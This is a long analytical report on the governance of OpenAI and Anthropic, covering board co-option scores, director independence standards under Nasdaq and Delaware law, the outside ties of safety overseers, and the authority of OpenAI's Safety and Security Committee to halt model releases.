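Their data included 18,196 yearly observations of co-option from 1996 to 2010 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and smaller listed American companies. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition. About half of these, or 34% of the board, had joined before the chief executive. As a chief executive's tenure lengthened, the independent share of the board stayed at around 69%, but a smaller share of those independent directors had joined before the chief executive. A company could truthfully report the same proportion of independent directors every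 year while the chief executive's influence grew.

Coles and colleagues measured co-option as the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office. It averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32. On more co-opted boards, the chief executive's risk of losing the job depended less on the previous year's share returns. The link was about two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, and it almost vanished when the board was fully co-opted.

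This result is about how boards responded to performance, not how often chief executives left. In the same analysis, when a company's shares had matched the market, chief executives left more often if the board was highly co-opted. Companies often disguise dismissals as resignations, so Coles and colleagues used a rough definition of dismissal, counting any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

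Moving from no co-option to full co-option was also associated with about 22% higher pay for the chief executive and 10% higher capital spending. The extra pay did not seem to compensate the chief executive for bearing more risk, because pay was no more closely tied to the share price and may have been tied less closely.

Independent directors who joined after the chief executive showed much the same pattern as co-opted directors in general. Companies with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive linked dismissal more closely to performance, paid the chief executive less and invested less. These longer-serving directors seem to have been the tougher monitors, even though they had usually hired the chief executive and might have been expected to defend their choice.

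### Whether later appointees are simply better directors

A chief executive might add directors because the company needs their skills. A board of experts might also be right to keep the chief executive after one bad year, since it could tell bad luck from bad management. On this view, co-option would be a sign that the board was improving.

Coles and colleagues tested other explanations for their results. Newer directors might react slowly because they lack experience of the company, so the researchers adjusted for directors' average length of service. They also adjusted for the chief executive's length of service, because long-serving chief executives might be powerful for reasons unrelated to appointments. The main results remained after these adjustments. The researchers also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of the company's lasting features, such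 as its industry.

The paper's most useful test relied on stock exchange rules proposed in 2002, which required a majority of independent directors, so companies that fell short had to add some. Each new independent director raised co-option because they joined after the sitting chief executive took office, and this increase was caused by the rule rather than the company's recent success. In this test, higher co-option still went with clearly higher pay for the chief executive. It also went with a weaker link between performance and dismissal, but that result was significant only at the 10% level. The effect on investment could easily have been chance.

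The test makes it less likely that success alone explains both the co-opted boards and the higher pay. It does not measure directors' competence, so better-qualified appointees could still be part of the explanation. However, that would not explain the pay result very well, because it is unclear why more expert directors would pay a chief executive more without tying the money more closely to performance.

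The rule change had an awkward side effect. A reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted.

Researchers disagree about whether co-option harms companies. Miah (2025) links co-opted boards to higher executive pay, more takeover defences and worse financial performance. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with co-opted boards innovate more, apparently because chief executives who worry less about dismissal are more willing to back risky research. Coles and colleagues also found preliminary signs that co-option went with higher company value at companies with high research spending and high company-specific risk, which describes AI developers well.

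A chief executive may also tell a friendly board more. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a theoretical model in which a well-informed chief executive shares more with directors who are somewhat on his side, while a mildly hostile board works better when he knows less and the directors need to find things out themselves. Managers at an AI developer know far more about a new AI model than part-time directors do, so this is a real argument for some sympathy between them.

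These benefits are less reassuring when the people appointed oversee safety. If co-option encourages a chief executive to take bigger risks, shareholders may gain because they share in the successes. The public could suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release without sharing in the profits, and a safety committee exists partly to prevent that.

### OpenAI's co-option score

OpenAI's board has changed so much that its co-option is easy to estimate. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed Altman and seven independent directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In July 2026, the foundation added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY. Christiano's arrival in September brought the board to eleven, assuming nobody has left.

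The agreement that brought Altman back to OpenAI also added Taylor to the board (TechCentral, *This is the new OpenAI board*, 2023). Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman were on the board by March 2024 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI Board of Directors*, 2024). Nakasone joined that June (Peters, *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*), and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, followed in January 2025 (The Verge, *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*).

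| Director | Joined the board | After Altman first became chief executive? | After his return in November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Before November 2023 | No (assumed) | No |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Yes | No, part of the same agreement |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | By March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | By March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
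| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Co-option** | | **9 ÷ 11 = 0.82** | **8 ÷ 11 = 0.73** |

Altman counts towards the size of the board but not as a co-opted director, because the aim is to measure his influence over other people's appointments. D'Angelo is the board's longest-serving director, according to Inside Philanthropy. If D'Angelo joined after Altman first became chief executive, the first figure rises to 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

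Both scores are well above the average of 0.47 in the study of American companies. D'Angelo is the only independent director who was on the board before Altman's return, so the share of directors who are independent and not co-opted is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, compared with an average of 0.34. Four of the Safety and Security Committee's five members, on the latest available membership, joined after Altman's return, which gives the committee a co-option score of 0.80.

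These scores measure how much of the board joined during Altman's leadership, but not how far he influenced the choices. The board appoints its own members, and he has one vote among eleven. Joining during his leadership does not necessarily make a director his ally. Christiano has publicly criticised the industry, and his appointment helped to meet a commitment to the attorneys general, but he counts as co-opted just as Vélez does.

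Counting only directors who joined after Altman returned in November 2023 creates the opposite problem. It excludes Taylor, whose appointment may be the one where Altman's bargaining power mattered most. The agreement settled Altman's job and the new board together, which is very close to the bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach described.

### Why the measure fails at Anthropic

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so there was no earlier board whose independent directors could have chosen him. Of the six directors in office in October 2026, he and Daniela Amodei are founders, and the other four joined later. Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, if Daniela Amodei counts as a director from the start.

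Anthropic's co-option figure is very weak evidence of its chief executive's influence. Every independent director appointed while he holds the job will count as co-opted, even one chosen by his critics, so the share of directors who are independent and not co-opted will stay at zero until he leaves. The same is true of any company that its founder has always run, such as Meta under Mark Zuckerberg. Adjusting for the chief executive's length of service, as Coles and colleagues did, cannot fix this because a founder has no predecessor whose board could be used for comparison.

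For Anthropic, it is more useful to ask who chose each director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose three of the six. The only other director who is not a founder is Yasmin Razavi, and the founders' votes now control her seat. If only she is counted as co-opted, the co-opted share of the board is one in six, or 0.17.

That figure probably understates the founders' influence, since they helped to pick the first trustees. Even without pressure from managers, people who believe in a company's aims may choose directors who share its outlook. When the trust appointed Narasimhan, Anthropic said he shared its conviction that health care and the life sciences were among the areas where AI could most improve people's lives. The head of a drug company would naturally believe this, and it doesn't show whether he would oppose a risky release.

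Letting a separate body choose directors makes it harder for a chief executive to shape the board, but it does not remove the bargaining power that a hard-to-replace chief executive has in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. Trustees who think nobody else could run Anthropic as well as Amodei might still avoid candidates he strongly dislikes, for fear that he would leave. They would have less reason to defer to him if they had a successor in mind.

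## Outside ties and the tests of independence

A director who does not owe their seat to the chief executive may still do business with the company, own its shares or be friends with its managers. These are outside ties, meaning financial, professional or social links between an overseer and the company, its managers, customers, investors or rivals. Stock exchanges, courts and AI developers use different rules to decide which ties matter.

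### Nasdaq's fixed limits

Nasdaq uses a general test and a list of fixed limits to determine whether a director is independent, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Nasdaq Director Independence Standards, Rule 5605* (2026). The company's own board applies the general test. Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* (2019) explains that executives and employees automatically fail this test, and that anyone else fails if the board thinks they have a relationship that would interfere with their independent judgement.

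The fixed limits, known as bright lines, disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. LawCast's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* (2019) and Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* describe the main ones:

- The company employed the director within the past three years.
- The company paid the director or a family member more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, not counting fees for serving on the board.
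- The director runs or controls an organisation that trades with the company, and a year's payments in either direction exceeded 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.
- The director is a partner in the company's outside auditor.

Someone who clears every line is not automatically independent, because the board must still apply the general test.

The $120,000 figure comes from an existing rule that required companies to disclose dealings with their directors above that amount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008) thought it appropriate for Nasdaq to use the same number, although nobody had shown that a director's judgement changes at that point.

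The limit on trade is very loose for a frontier AI developer because it rises with the developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Five per cent of that is $1.65 billion, so the chief executive of a customer that pays Anthropic more than a billion dollars a year could still pass this test as a director of Anthropic.

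The New York Stock Exchange measures the same payments against the revenue of the director's own company, with a limit of 2% of that revenue or $1 million, whichever is greater. Suppose a bank with revenue of $15 billion pays $500 million a year to an AI developer with revenue of $30 billion, and the bank's chief executive is a director of the developer. The limit would be $1.5 billion under Nasdaq's test and $300 million under New York's, so the chief executive would pass the first and fail the second, despite having the same reasons to favour the developer in both cases.

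Owning shares does not stop a director from counting as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Exchanges worry mainly about directors who side with managers against shareholders, and a director who owns shares has a reason to take the shareholders' side. But the same shares may give a director who oversees safety a reason to avoid a costly delay.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the audit, pay and nominating committees, although Anthropic can use the controlled-company exemption for some of these. Nasdaq has no equivalent requirement for a safety committee.

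### Delaware's case-by-case approach

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Delaware courts have traditionally judged a director's independence separately for each decision, and in relation to the people it affects. A director could be independent enough to set the chief executive's pay but not to decide whether the company should sue the director's old friend.

*In re Oracle*, a 2003 decision, shows how far a judge may look beyond financial ties when assessing a director's independence. Shareholders accused four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares when they knew that disappointing results were coming. Oracle asked two new outside directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and they recommended dropping the case.

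One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two investigators. Another was an important donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving more. The judge, Leo Strine, ruled that the investigators had failed to prove their independence, because people in their position might find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of serious wrongdoing. He did not find that they had been dishonest.

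In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court extended this reasoning to gratitude. The case arose from a deadly outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream, and is better known for its ruling on directors' duty to monitor safety. The court also considered whether one director, W. J. Rankin, could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Rankin had spent almost his whole career at Blue Bell, had risen there with the Kruse family's support, and had a college building named after him thanks partly to the family's fundraising.

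A lower court had treated Rankin as independent, in part because he had once voted against Kruse's interests on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The Supreme Court disagreed, since suing someone is a much more serious step than opposing them on governance. Similarly, a safety director or committee member who has asked for more testing several times has shown some independence, but might still hesitate to block the company's most important product of the year.

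In March 2025, Delaware made it harder to bring such challenges at listed companies. Under the amended law, if a company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standard, a court presumes that the director has no conflict in a transaction to which they are not a party. A challenger must bring substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption.

The change gives the board's own opinion more weight, because a director whom the board finds independent for Nasdaq's purposes now also has an advantage in court. Anthropic's directors could benefit because the company is listed on Nasdaq. OpenAI's directors could not benefit until OpenAI Group PBC lists its shares. Anthropic's trustees could not benefit at all, since they are not directors.

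### OpenAI's standard and Anthropic's ban on shares

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be people outside management who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This standard resembles Nasdaq's general test, but without the list of relationships that automatically disqualify a director.

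The wording is stricter than Nasdaq's in one respect, because it disqualifies anyone with a relationship that *could* compromise their judgement, while Nasdaq's general test covers relationships that *would* interfere with it. But the directors apply the standard to one another, and the agreement sets no limit on payments and no waiting period after employment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to publish which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

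The standard also covers only the PBC's board. The agreement requires the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to stay off that board but does not define independence for the committee's members. A stock market listing would probably not change this, since the exchange's rules would apply to the listed company's directors and not to those of the nonprofit above it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a firmer rule on financial ties. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reported that trustees cannot buy or hold Anthropic shares and that their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or on any action it takes. Because shareholding is banned, no board has to judge whether a trustee's stake is too large.

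The ban covers only one kind of tie. A trustee could still be a close friend of a founder, or lead an organisation that hopes for Anthropic's support. The trust's rules are designed to give the trustees "a degree of independence" together with a close working relationship with the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

| Standard | Who it covers | Who decides | Shareholding | Friendship |
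|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Directors of listed companies | The company's board, within fixed limits | Allowed | Matters only if the board thinks so |
| Delaware courts | Directors whose independence someone challenges | A judge, now with a presumption in favour of many listed companies' directors | Depends on the case | Can matter |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Directors of OpenAI Group PBC | That company's board | No specific rule | Matters only if the board thinks so |
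| LTBT rules | Anthropic's trustees | Fixed rule on shares and profits | Banned | No known rule |

### What ties do on ordinary company boards

Most of the evidence that friendship affects oversight comes from ordinary company boards, where researchers have measured pay, dismissals and acquisitions. None of the following four studies covered safety.

*It Pays to Have Friends* (Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, 2009) compared boards that were independent only by the usual formal test with boards that were also socially independent of the chief executive. A director could fail the social test by sharing a background with the chief executive, such as having attended the same university. Boards that passed only the formal test paid the chief executive more, and the chief executive's pay and dismissal depended less on performance.

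This directly challenges the exchange's approach, because the formal test missed friendships that were associated with weaker oversight. It doesn't prove that friendship weakened the oversight. A company might appoint its chief executive's friends because he is already powerful, and his power might also explain his pay.

Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate found evidence of that first step in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). Powerful chief executives were more likely to gain directors already connected to them. Companies with more of these connections also made more acquisitions that reduced the companies' own value, which suggests that connected directors were less willing to stop a bad deal.

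Making directors disclose their friendships, the obvious remedy, may make the problem worse. In an experiment with directors, Jacob Rose and colleagues found that friendship made them more willing to favour the chief executive at the company's expense, and that disclosing the friendship made them more willing still (*Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, 2014). This may be because people who have been open about a conflict feel they have done their duty and can relax.

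The experiment can isolate the effect of disclosure, which company records can't, but its directors were responding to an invented case. Disclosure also lets outsiders press a conflicted director to step aside, a benefit the experiment did not set out to measure. The result is a better reason to attach a consequence to disclosure, such as recusal, than to keep ties secret.

James Westphal took a more favourable view of friendship in *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), finding that social ties between chief executives and outside directors could increase the advice that passed between them. A chief executive may admit doubts to a friend that he would hide from a critic, and a friend may know him well enough to give advice he will accept.

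These findings are compatible because advising and judging are separate jobs. An overseer who gets on well with managers might learn early that a safety test went badly and give useful advice about fixing it. The friendship becomes a problem when the fix fails and the overseer has to decide whether to block the release. OpenAI's SSC has to make such decisions. Anthropic's trustees mostly advise and choose directors, so warm relations with managers probably do less damage, at least until the trustees have to consider replacing a director who always supports the founders.

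### Customers, competitors and advisers at OpenAI

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI's boards as the company considered a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Not For Private Gain pointed out that their companies, Nubank and BNY, are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

Vince also chairs the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The agreement with California reserves that committee for independent directors. If OpenAI is keeping to the agreement, its board must have decided that BNY's status as a customer of OpenAI does not compromise Vince's judgement. That may well be right, but OpenAI has not explained how it reached such a decision.

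It is hard to predict how being a customer would affect a director's view of safety. A bank that has built services on OpenAI's models would want better models soon, but it would also suffer if one of them leaked account details or helped criminals break into its systems. The clearer conflict is over commercial terms, such as the price a large customer pays.

Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app through which people use chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Quora is therefore a customer of OpenAI and competes with ChatGPT for users. Delaying a new OpenAI model could hurt Poe by depriving it of a popular product, or help it by holding back ChatGPT. As a member of the SSC, D'Angelo may also see confidential information about unreleased models that would be valuable to any competitor.

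Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is also chief executive of the AI company Sierra, as Omni's *Open AI stärker styrelsen inför börsnoteringen* noted. He left the SSC in 2024, so this tie is less directly relevant to release decisions. But he leads the Foundation's board, which chooses the SSC's members.

Zico Kolter's outside ties come from his expertise. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) described him as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a startup specialising in AI safety and security, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. He was previously chief data scientist at C3.ai, a business software company. OpenAI did not mention any recusals in its announcement, and he may have changed jobs since.

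A firm like Gray Swan can benefit when developers take security seriously, since they are its natural customers. That could make Kolter more inclined to ask for testing, which is not the bias most people fear in a safety overseer. His tie to the firm would be a problem if the committee had to assess Gray Swan's own work or choose between its methods and a rival's. If OpenAI were a large customer, he might also worry that a dispute over a release would lose the firm business.

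Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had formally requested delays to two model releases. This is some evidence that his ties have not made him passive, but it shows little about how he would handle a case in which Gray Swan had a stake.

Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's SSC, is a former head of the National Security Agency, and OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed that contract. If it did, Nakasone would have known more than his colleagues about how the armed forces might use the technology, but he might also have been more sympathetic to the Pentagon.

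### Christiano's recusals

Paul Christiano has professional ties to OpenAI, to its main rival, Anthropic, and to the US government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Anthropic's seven founders worked there for part of that time and left in 2021, according to TIME. In 2023, Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models.

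Christiano's employment at OpenAI ended more than three years ago, so it would not disqualify him under Nasdaq's bright-line independence test. A Delaware judge could still consider old friendships and loyalties, which might pull Christiano towards either company. Neither he nor the Foundation said, in announcing his appointment, whether he still holds any equity from his time at OpenAI.

The OpenAI Foundation announced two recusals in a footnote. In his work as a government adviser, Christiano will step aside from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects CAISI's decisions from his role at OpenAI, but the recusals don't cover his work at OpenAI, where his role at CAISI could affect decisions. The Foundation announced nothing about his former role at Anthropic.

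Suppose CAISI tests an OpenAI model and finds a weakness that OpenAI's staff consider minor. Christiano would take no part in the test, but he could then sit on the committee that decides whether OpenAI should delay the model because of the result. He might be reluctant to dismiss his government colleagues' work. That reluctance would be an outside influence on his judgement, even though many people would welcome it. The SSC might also discuss whether to match a safety measure at Anthropic, and he may know something about Anthropic's plans from his time as a trustee.

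Recusal has a drawback here too, because CAISI loses Christiano's help with every company's models, including those of developers he has never worked for. Evaluating models is one of CAISI's main jobs, and he is one of the few people in government who once led alignment research at a frontier developer. An equally broad recusal at OpenAI would defeat the purpose of appointing him, because the SSC needs him most when it is deciding how dangerous a model is.

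In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the risks. He also argued that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. That standard also makes sense for overseers with ties like his, but it is hard to apply because the SSC's discussions are private.

### Anthropic's directors

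Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, runs the drug company Novartis. When the trust appointed him, Anthropic did not say whether Novartis buys its models. If it does, his position is much like that of Vélez and Vince, except that he is known to sit on a safety committee.

Narasimhan's pay also ties him to Anthropic. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, the company's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, share awards worth $325,000 a year. He also chairs the pay committee, which would bring his total to $455,000 a year, about 71% of it in shares.

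Awards like these are normal at listed companies and probably matter little to someone who already runs a multinational. But they seem inconsistent with the trust's design. The trustees cannot own any shares, in case it affects their judgement, yet the directors they choose to oversee safety will receive new shares every year.

The committee's other member, Chris Liddell, worked in the White House under President Trump. Anthropic's business depends on government decisions about regulation and contracts, so his contacts could help the company. They could also make him reluctant to support a safety measure that his former colleagues oppose. Both points are conjecture, as is the equivalent worry about Nakasone.

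Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL. Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic. An investor's representative can be independent of management under Nasdaq's rules, and may be a demanding critic of managers who waste money. But Razavi has a clearer financial conflict than any director the trust appointed when the board considers a costly safety delay.

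Jay Kreps left the board, and loops presumed that he resigned over a conflict of interest. If that is right, an outside tie has already changed the board's membership. Nothing public suggests that the conflict distorted a decision before he left.

### Anthropic's trustees

Despite the ban on shares, the trustees have a financial tie to Anthropic. The prospectus shows that the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, receives $425,000 a year in cash and the other trustees receive $400,000 each. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who earned a third of either amount for consulting would not count as independent. Fees for oversight are different, because any paid overseer must be paid by someone, and Anthropic describes the payments as compensation only for time and service.

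A fixed fee gives trustees a reason to want to keep their positions, but no reason to want higher profits. Since the trustees elect one another for one-year terms, a trustee who valued the fee would need to stay on good terms with the other trustees more than with Anthropic's managers. The managers still have some influence because the trustees consult the company when choosing new members.

The trust itself also depends on Anthropic's money. The company paid it $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. At the current rate, five trustees would have received about $1.5 million of that, so most of the money presumably went to other things, such as staff and advisers. A well-funded trust can hire its own experts and so should rely less on the company's account of events, provided Anthropic cannot cut the budget when it dislikes their advice.

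Shah is also one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund appears to be the subsidiary that, according to Mint, holds about 847 million Anthropic shares, just under 5% of the total. At the $74 share price assumed in the prospectus, the shares were worth about $63 billion. The board can give the subsidiary more shares each time the price rises by another 50%.

Shah would not personally profit from those shares. But he leads a body that is supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and he will also help to manage a fund that can do more good when Anthropic's share price is high. He runs a global health charity, so he knows what even a small part of $63 billion could pay for. A rule that he must step aside if the fund considers grants to his own charity would deal with one conflict, but not with the more general one between his two roles.

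OpenAI's overseers face a similar problem on a larger scale. Every member of the SSC is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion. The agreement with California addresses this by requiring SSC members to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not any shareholder's financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. Anthropic's trustees must also pursue a public purpose, though the trust's purpose includes balancing this with profit.

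Social ties among the trustees and founders were strongest at the beginning. In 2023, TheWrap reported that Anthropic's leaders were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and that at least two trustees had links to it. These were Christiano and Zachary Robinson, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both have since left the trust.

Shah is connected to the same circle through GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he was managing director and which Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Hwang and Kim's social test was meant to capture this sort of link, which a ban on owning shares does not affect. The link might make Shah more willing to trust Anthropic's leaders, or it might equally mean that he takes the risks of AI as seriously as the founders said they did when they started the company.

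The newer trustees have fewer obvious links to the founders. Christopher Stubbs is a professor at Harvard, and Narasimhan serves on its medical school's board of fellows, but the university is so large that they may never have met. In *Oracle*, the court based its decision on university ties, but also on a past teacher-student relationship and large donations.

A natural check on Richard Fontaine's independence is whether Anthropic, its investors or its rivals help fund the think tank he leads. Ben Bernanke's public record suggests no special link to AI companies.

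Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to a job at Anthropic exposed a different gap. When he became a trustee seven months earlier, Anthropic (2026) quoted him praising its leaders' "genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of their work. Nasdaq's rules would prevent Anthropic from treating a recent employee as an independent director, but they don't restrict an independent director from later becoming an employee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before taking a job at the company would reduce the temptation to impress a future employer, but it would also make trusteeship less attractive to mid-career people.

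### From a tie to an effect

No public evidence shows that any of these ties changed a safety decision at OpenAI or Anthropic. Research on company boards associates ties with weaker oversight on average across many companies. That pattern can justify a rule about who may serve, but it isn't evidence of how D'Angelo voted on a particular release or why.

Showing that an outside tie had an effect would require records of individual decisions, including who took part, what each person had been told, how they voted and whether their position differed from that of colleagues without the same tie. Neither company publishes this information about its safety overseers, so the lack of a proven effect is only weak evidence that there was none. The table gives only the likely direction of pressure.

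| Overseer | Documented tie | Likely pressure on a decision about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Vélez and Vince | Run companies that are OpenAI customers | Mixed: they want better models soon, but unsafe ones could harm their companies |
| D'Angelo | Runs a company that buys from OpenAI and competes with it | Unclear |
| Kolter | Adviser to an AI security firm, as of 2024 | Towards more testing, unless the firm depends on OpenAI's business |
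| Christiano | Former OpenAI employee and Anthropic trustee; government adviser | Unclear, with pulls in several directions |
| Narasimhan | Will receive share awards; runs a possible customer | Slightly towards release |
| Shah | Will help to manage a fund that apparently holds Anthropic shares | Slightly towards release, though trustees do not decide on releases |

### Why experts usually have ties

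Only a few organisations have built frontier AI models, and most people who understand these models well have worked for one of those organisations, advised one or taken research funding from one. A rule that excluded everyone with such a tie would exclude most of the people able to recognise a serious flaw in a safety test.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert with ties to the company notices 80% of dangerous flaws and argues for a delay in 70% of those cases. He would object to 56% of the dangerous models. An outsider with no ties notices only 40% of the flaws, but always argues for a delay when he does. On these numbers, the expert is the better overseer unless his ties keep him silent about half or more of the flaws he notices.

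Appointing both the expert and the outsider is better than appointing either alone. If they notice flaws independently and never tell each other what they find, at least one of them will object to about 74% of the dangerous models. If each tells the other about every flaw, the figure rises to 88%, because the outsider will then act on problems that only the expert could have found. The expert's ties do the most harm when they lead him to keep a concern to himself.

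A job that ended years ago is easier to accept than a continuing contract, because it may leave friendships but provides no current income that managers can threaten. Overseers can often sell shares or give up an advisory post without losing their knowledge, so companies have less excuse for leaving those ties in place than for appointing someone who used to work in the industry.

The two companies' committees differ in their members' backgrounds. At least two of the SSC's members, Kolter and Christiano, are AI researchers with ties to the field, and they serve alongside people from business, law and the armed forces. Both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, come from outside AI. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company behaves when a regulator can reject its product. But neither he nor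 Liddell is likely to spot a subtle flaw in a model evaluation without help. If that help comes only from Anthropic's staff, the committee will depend on the people whose work it is checking.

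## What a safety committee can see and stop

To stop a dangerous release, safety overseers need the authority to halt it and enough information to know that they should. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the authority, at least on paper. Its information is harder to assess because most of it comes from the managers and staff whose work the committee reviews. Outsiders know about both from the agreement with California, OpenAI's statements, court testimony and news reports.

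### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of rules for severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

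A major release goes through roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model and its safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards the model needs.
3. Senior managers accept or reject the recommendations.
4. Managers brief the SSC on the safety evaluations.
5. The SSC lets the release proceed, asks for more information, requires changes or halts it.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage carried by techyes (2026). The SSC has five part-time members. They cannot repeat the tests themselves, so they depend on other people's summaries.

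In September 2024, OpenAI said that, besides a briefing before each launch, the SSC would receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and would have regular contact with safety and security staff. The SSC would also approve the framework that sets the criteria for a launch. Contact with staff could be especially useful because a tester might mention a doubt that managers had left out of the briefing.

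A later description is less definite. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the model goes to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This could mean the committee considers every major model at every stage, or only the cases managers bring to it, in which case managers decide much of what it sees.

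### The power to halt and the power to approve

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The SSC could stop a release even if the model stays below the thresholds. For example, a chatbot might stay below them because it doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, while tests suggest that it worsens some users' delusions. Kolter seems to see the committee's job this broadly. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025), he told O'Brien that the issues needing attention include AI's effect on people's mental health.

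The agreement also requires a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. A right to approve can be stronger than a right to halt. For example, OpenAI might want to release a model on Friday when the committee received the test results on Thursday and is still undecided. OpenAI would have to wait if the release needed the committee's approval, but it could go ahead if the committee could only order a halt and did not do so in time.

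OpenAI had to send this contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. It also hasn't published the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, although Not For Private Gain has asked it to. Outsiders therefore don't know which of the two rules applies on that Friday, how many members must agree, or what would happen if the company refused to comply.

Kolter talks about requesting delays, but the agreement lets the committee require them. The difference would matter only if managers refused a request. The Foundation could then presumably enforce the contract in court or replace the company's directors, but most of the people who would make that decision also sit on the company's board.

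The attorneys general give the committee some outside support. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that they could intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. Under the agreement, the Foundation must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

### Deciding on the mission alone

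OpenAI Group PBC's founding document suspends the usual balancing of interests when directors decide safety and security matters. On those matters the directors, like the members of the SSC, may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a two-month delay would cost the company $1 billion, they may not take that loss into account.

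A director can often restate a commercial argument as one about the mission. For example, they could argue that a delay might let a less careful rival take the lead, or leave OpenAI with less money for safety research. Either claim could be true, but a director who dislikes the delay for other reasons may believe it too readily. Because the rule governs people's reasons, an attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that someone had broken it.

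The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security decision. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase as of September 2026. In 2025, the campaign regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict.

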